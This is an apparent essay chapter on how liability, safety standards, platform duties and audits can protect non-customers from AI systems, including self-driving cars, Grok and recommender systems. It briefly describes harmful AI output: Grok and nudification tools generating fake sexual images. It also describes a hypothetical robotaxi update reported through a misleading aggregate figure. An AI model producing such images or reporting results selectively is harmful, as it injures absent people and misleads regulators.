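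A Senate draft would require AI companies to show that they had taken reasonable precautions. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the override covered state liability rules, non-customers could lose rights to compensation in exchange for a duty that the federal government might not enforce.

Other bills, such as the failed Florida bill on advanced driving systems, would openly narrow liability. If such systems are safer than human drivers, supporters have a reasonable argument that large awards could delay cars that would save pedestrians' lives. But in a case like *Benavides*, removing punitive damages without any other change would leave the company paying for only a third of the harm. A legislature could instead limit punitive damages and make the manufacturer pay whatever compensation the driver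 cannot. The company would then face no penalty beyond the harm, and its exposure weight would stay close to 1.

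## Requiring protection directly: safety standards, platform duties and audits

Liability influences developers through what they expect to pay after somebody is hurt. A government can also set in advance how much protection strangers must have. On the narrow road, the car leaves the cyclist only one metre because the cyclist's exposure weight is too low to make waiting worthwhile for the developer. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 miles per hour. If a regulator made that distance compulsory for self-driving cars, the car would have to wait.

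An engineer can build such a rule into the planner as a limit on its choices. The planner still looks for the path $x$ with the lowest cost, but only among paths that leave enough room:

$$\min_x \; c(x) + w\,h(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x) \ge 1.5$$

Here $c(x)$ is the cost of delay and discomfort, $h(x)$ is the expected harm to the cyclist in dollars, $w$ is the cyclist's exposure weight, and $d(x)$ is the distance in metres. The limit applies even if $w$ is zero, but it guarantees only the minimum distance. If the car could leave more than 1.5 metres by waiting a little longer, the low weight would again make it less likely to do so.

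A company has a financial reason to obey a rule only if breaking it costs more than following it, so a fine is also a form of financial exposure. But a regulator can impose a fine before anyone is hurt, and no victim has to trace the harm, prove fault and collect damages. The fine therefore avoids most of the discounts that cut the expected payment for a million-dollar harm to $81,000.

Requiring a minimum distance cannot protect the baker from a false accusation. For harms like that, a law can require the company to look for harm its system causes, or give the victim a right to demand action.

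### Pedestrian tests in Europe and the US

Since its first ratings in 1997, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has tested how badly cars injure pedestrians. It fires dummy heads and legs at the front of the car. Pedestrian protection originally had a separate score, which buyers could ignore. Since 2009 it has counted towards the overall star rating, so a manufacturer that wants five stars must protect people outside the car even if its customers care only about themselves. Since 2005, EU law has also required new models to meet a minimum standard of pedestrian protection.

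The US government began rating cars in the late 1970s but did not decide to add a pedestrian test until 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, planned to start with the 2026 model year. Shepardson (2025) reports that NHTSA postponed its new ratings by a year after a group representing nearly all major carmakers complained that the agency had not published its procedures for testing how well cars protect pedestrians in a crash. The complaint was fair, since carmakers cannot design for an unpublished test, but the delay also held up the new ratings for automatic braking.

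Unlike a rating, which only informs buyers, a mandatory standard applies to every new car. In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that works for pedestrians at speeds of up to 45 miles per hour, in daylight and in the dark. In one test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars. Mobileye's RSS rules let a car assume that a hidden child will not do this, so a car that relied on that assumption could satisfy RSS but fail the federal test.

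NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, a carmakers' trade group sued to overturn the rule, arguing that some of its requirements were impractical with existing technology. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the deadline was still in place in spring 2026.

The American standard has no cyclist test, although Euro NCAP has had one since 2018. A manufacturer could therefore meet the standard without improving the car's behaviour on the narrow road.

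### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard. The government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government must have particular regard to these principles when deciding whether to authorise a car to drive itself.

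The government published a draft in June 2026. Its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft says that companies training or testing their software on data from human drivers should use data from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. That would help with programs that learn by imitation, which can otherwise copy how people squeeze past cyclists.

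Under the draft, self-driving cars should also keep risk low for people inside and outside them, and no group should suffer a "disproportionate increase in risk". A company could not justify a large increase in danger to cyclists by showing that its passengers were safer. But the draft does not define "disproportionate", so the rule's effect depends largely on how officials interpret the word.

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government answered that early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. Suppose careful drivers injure one cyclist in every 2 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would have about a 61 percent chance of injuring no cyclists in its first million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 6 million miles without injuring a cyclist before we could be reasonably confident that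 it was safer. The draft's test is therefore how a car behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and keeps a safe distance.

Some respondents also thought the standard was too low for machines, which could meet it while still causing injuries that a small delay to passengers would have prevented. The government chose the lower standard partly because a draft UN regulation uses it and partly because a higher one could delay the introduction of cars that would save lives. That is a reasonable starting point, but the standard will become easier to meet as the technology improves unless the government raises it.

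The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027. Once the system is running, the government must publish an annual report on the cars' safety.

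### Europe's duty to look for harm

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content, violence against women, and threats to elections and public security. The companies must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

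These duties apply whether or not the victim has an account. The DSA also lets anyone report illegal content and challenge the platform's decision. The baker could therefore demand an answer about the accusation without joining the site, but he would have to find the post first.

The biggest penalties so far have mostly concerned harm to customers. The Commission imposed its first fine, 120 million euros, on X in December 2025 because X's paid blue ticks misled users, its archive of adverts was hard to use, and it obstructed outside researchers (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu 200 million euros for failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). In July it fined AliExpress, another shopping site, a record 550 million euros for failing to stop sales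 of counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

Unsafe goods can also hurt people who did not buy them, and researchers need access to study harm to anyone. But the Commission's investigation of Grok is a better test of whether the DSA protects outsiders, since a woman in a fake sexual image may never have used X. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk, even though X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse images as a "low risk item".

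X had therefore produced the required documents without examining one of its most dangerous features. Critics call this box-ticking, and it is likely wherever a company both chooses what to assess and grades the result. The Commission can make box-ticking harder by comparing the reports with outside evidence. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two examples. The Commission criticised Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own site. In a preliminary finding, it called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" because the company had not properly considered outside research.

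The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must now examine whether its recommender system spreads illegal goods and measure whether its remedies work. Without such a requirement, a company with a low exposure weight for outsiders would have little reason to check these things.

A ban leaves less room for a poor assessment. Vergnolle notes that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, but doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

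### The right to have an image removed

The US Take It Down Act gives people the right to demand the removal of intimate images of themselves, including fake ones, posted without their consent. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that a platform must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026 and can seek a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

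A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could therefore face penalties of about 5.3 million dollars, even if none of the victims could prove a financial loss. For these images, the FTC's power makes up for the difficulty of valuing humiliation and the cost of hiring a lawyer, which both weaken private lawsuits. The penalties go to the government, though, so the victim gets the image removed but no compensation.

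The first public results concern websites that few people would defend. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites that allegedly gave people no way to request removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports the first seizures of website domains in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. Neither result shows how many ordinary platforms meet the 48-hour deadline or how many victims have had pictures removed.

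The law could also encourage wrongful removals. A platform risks a penalty if it rejects a valid request, but not if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Copyright complaints create a similar incentive. A politician could falsely report an embarrassing but newsworthy photograph as an intimate image, and the platform might remove it if nobody checks the claim within two days. Requiring platforms to restore wrongly removed pictures, and penalising people who knowingly make false requests, would reduce this risk without slowing the removal of real abuse.

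### What happened after Germany's NetzDG

The best evidence that a duty on platforms can protect outsiders comes from the NetzDG, the German law that Facebook was preparing for when it opened its second moderation centre there in 2017. From January 2018, social media companies with more than 2 million users in Germany faced fines of up to 50 million euros if they failed to deal promptly with illegal hate speech that users had reported, which usually meant within 24 hours in obvious cases.

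Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". They used a Google program to score each tweet from 0 to 1 on how rude or disrespectful it was. They compared users whose tweets had been most hostile before the law with everyone else. If an unrelated event had made all Germans more polite, both groups should have changed.

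The hostile users' average score fell by 0.073 more than other users' did, a difference equal to about 19 percent of the earlier average for all users. For followers of the far-right party AfD, the fall was about 5 percent. A drop of 0.073 is roughly the difference between calling for "refugee scum" to be removed from Germany and calling for "these refugees" to get out. The study could include only tweets that were still online, so the fall partly reflects posts that Twitter had deleted. Users may also have chosen milder words.

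Jiménez Durán and colleagues also tested whether violence fell, using data on 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, from property damage to assault and arson. They compared areas where many people followed the AfD's Facebook page with areas where few did. After the law, incidents fell by about 1 percent more for each standard deviation increase in an area's followers per person, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 1.3 percent.

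Several checks support the result. The areas had followed similar trends before the law. The fall was linked to Facebook followers and not to AfD voters, so a general change of mood in far-right areas is unlikely to explain it. Attacks by groups fell twice as much as attacks by individuals, and surveys found no improvement in attitudes to refugees. These findings suggest the law made attacks harder to organise, although the study could identify the number of attackers in only 9 percent of incidents.

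The size of the effect is less certain than the margin of error implies, because most areas had no incidents in most quarters and the study transformed the counts using a method that gives reliable percentages only for large counts. Compared with the average of the transformed counts before the law, the same estimate is a fall of between 7 and 8 percent. Both figures compare German areas with one another, so neither measures the law's total effect. For a national estimate, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries and found about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year. The accuracy of that figure depends on how closely the combination matches what would have happened in Germany without the law.

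Refugees could benefit without having an account or suing. The platforms did not appear to lose customers. Their number of users in Germany rose by about 8 percent relative to sites the law did not cover and to the same sites in other countries. But moderation costs money, so the platforms may still have had good commercial reasons not to do more of it voluntarily.

### Did the platforms delete too much?

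Critics of the NetzDG predicted that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* examined deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the three countries. Legal experts judged between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the comments lawful.

These percentages do not show that the NetzDG caused the deletions. Sweden had no similar system of fines, and its deleted comments were mostly lawful too. Platforms remove spam and insults that break their own rules, and the owner of a Facebook page can also delete comments. The study also does not show what share of all lawful comments was deleted, which we would need to know to measure the harm to the people who wrote them.

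Other evidence suggests that platforms remove both too much and too little. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, noted that platforms rejected most of the complaints they received in the law's first months, and that Twitter acted on about 11 percent. When the Counter Extremism Project reported illegal videos to YouTube in early 2020, the company blocked 35 percent of them. *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* found that platforms removed legal posts they believed to be illegal while leaving illegal ones online. Better legal training for moderators might correct both errors, but higher fines would not.

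Since February 2024 the DSA has largely taken over from the NetzDG. It gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their posts, which slightly discourages wrongful removal. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, objects more fundamentally that both laws leave private companies to decide what people may say. A government could also threaten fines to press a platform into removing lawful criticism.

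Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law, so that platforms do not have to remove anything that was legal before. Openness would also help, because people need to see a regulator's reasoning to check whether it is abusing its power. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission did not publish its decision to fine X. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it instead.

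Governments can also press regulators to do less. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X's court challenge to the fine. The Commission says it will defend the decision. A platform that can count on its home government to resist foreign fines has less reason to fear them, however strict the written rules are.

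### Checking what a system counts

A regulator could require companies to disclose the objectives their systems optimise. X's published weights let outsiders calculate that its ranking could favour a false accusation over a photo of a flower show. A moderation company could likewise disclose the threshold at which it removes posts, which would show how heavily it weighs missed harms against wrongful removals. Publishing the exact threshold might help people write abuse that scores just below it, so the company could give the threshold to auditors and publish only the relative weighting.

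Disclosure has limits. A formula made up entirely of users' reactions has no weight on harm to the baker for auditors to inspect, and two systems with the same weights can behave differently because their predictions differ. Auditors therefore also need to count the people who get hurt. The table shows invented results for two versions of a robotaxi program, each driven 100 million miles.

| People injured | Old version | New version | Change |
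|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 400 | 200 | −50% |
| People in other vehicles | 300 | 310 | +3% |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Cyclists | 50 | 90 | +80% |
| All non-customers | 450 | 550 | +22% |
| Everyone | 850 | 750 | −12% |

The company could truthfully announce that its update had cut injuries by 12 percent, even though its passengers received all of the benefit and 100 more people outside its cars were injured. A regulator that asked for each group's injuries separately, rather than only the total, would notice this increase and could require the company to explain it or withdraw the update. The regulator should also ask how serious the injuries were, since a count doesn't distinguish a bruise from a lost leg.

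Reports should also compare each version both with human drivers and with the version it replaces. If human drivers would have injured 200 cyclists over the same distance, the company could reply that even its new version halves the danger to cyclists. That would probably satisfy Britain's draft principles, even though cyclists would be worse off than before the update.

Measuring harm to small groups takes more data. Over 10 million miles, the same rates would give about five injured cyclists for the old version and nine for the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simulated tests can supply some of the missing data if they include enough cyclists. For a chatbot, auditors could test two versions of the same request, one in which the user is at risk and one in which an absent person is. For an image generator, they could upload photographs of volunteers and measure how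 often the system undresses them. People from the affected groups should help choose these tests, because they may know of harms that the company's staff have never come across. A panel of cyclists would probably mention close passes that end without a collision, which the table doesn't include.

Under the DSA, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this arrangement, along with rechecks of some of the auditors' measurements, on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors often reported pollution as just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. Smoke from a chimney is easier to measure than the harm a recommender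 system does, but the auditors' conflict of interest is the same.
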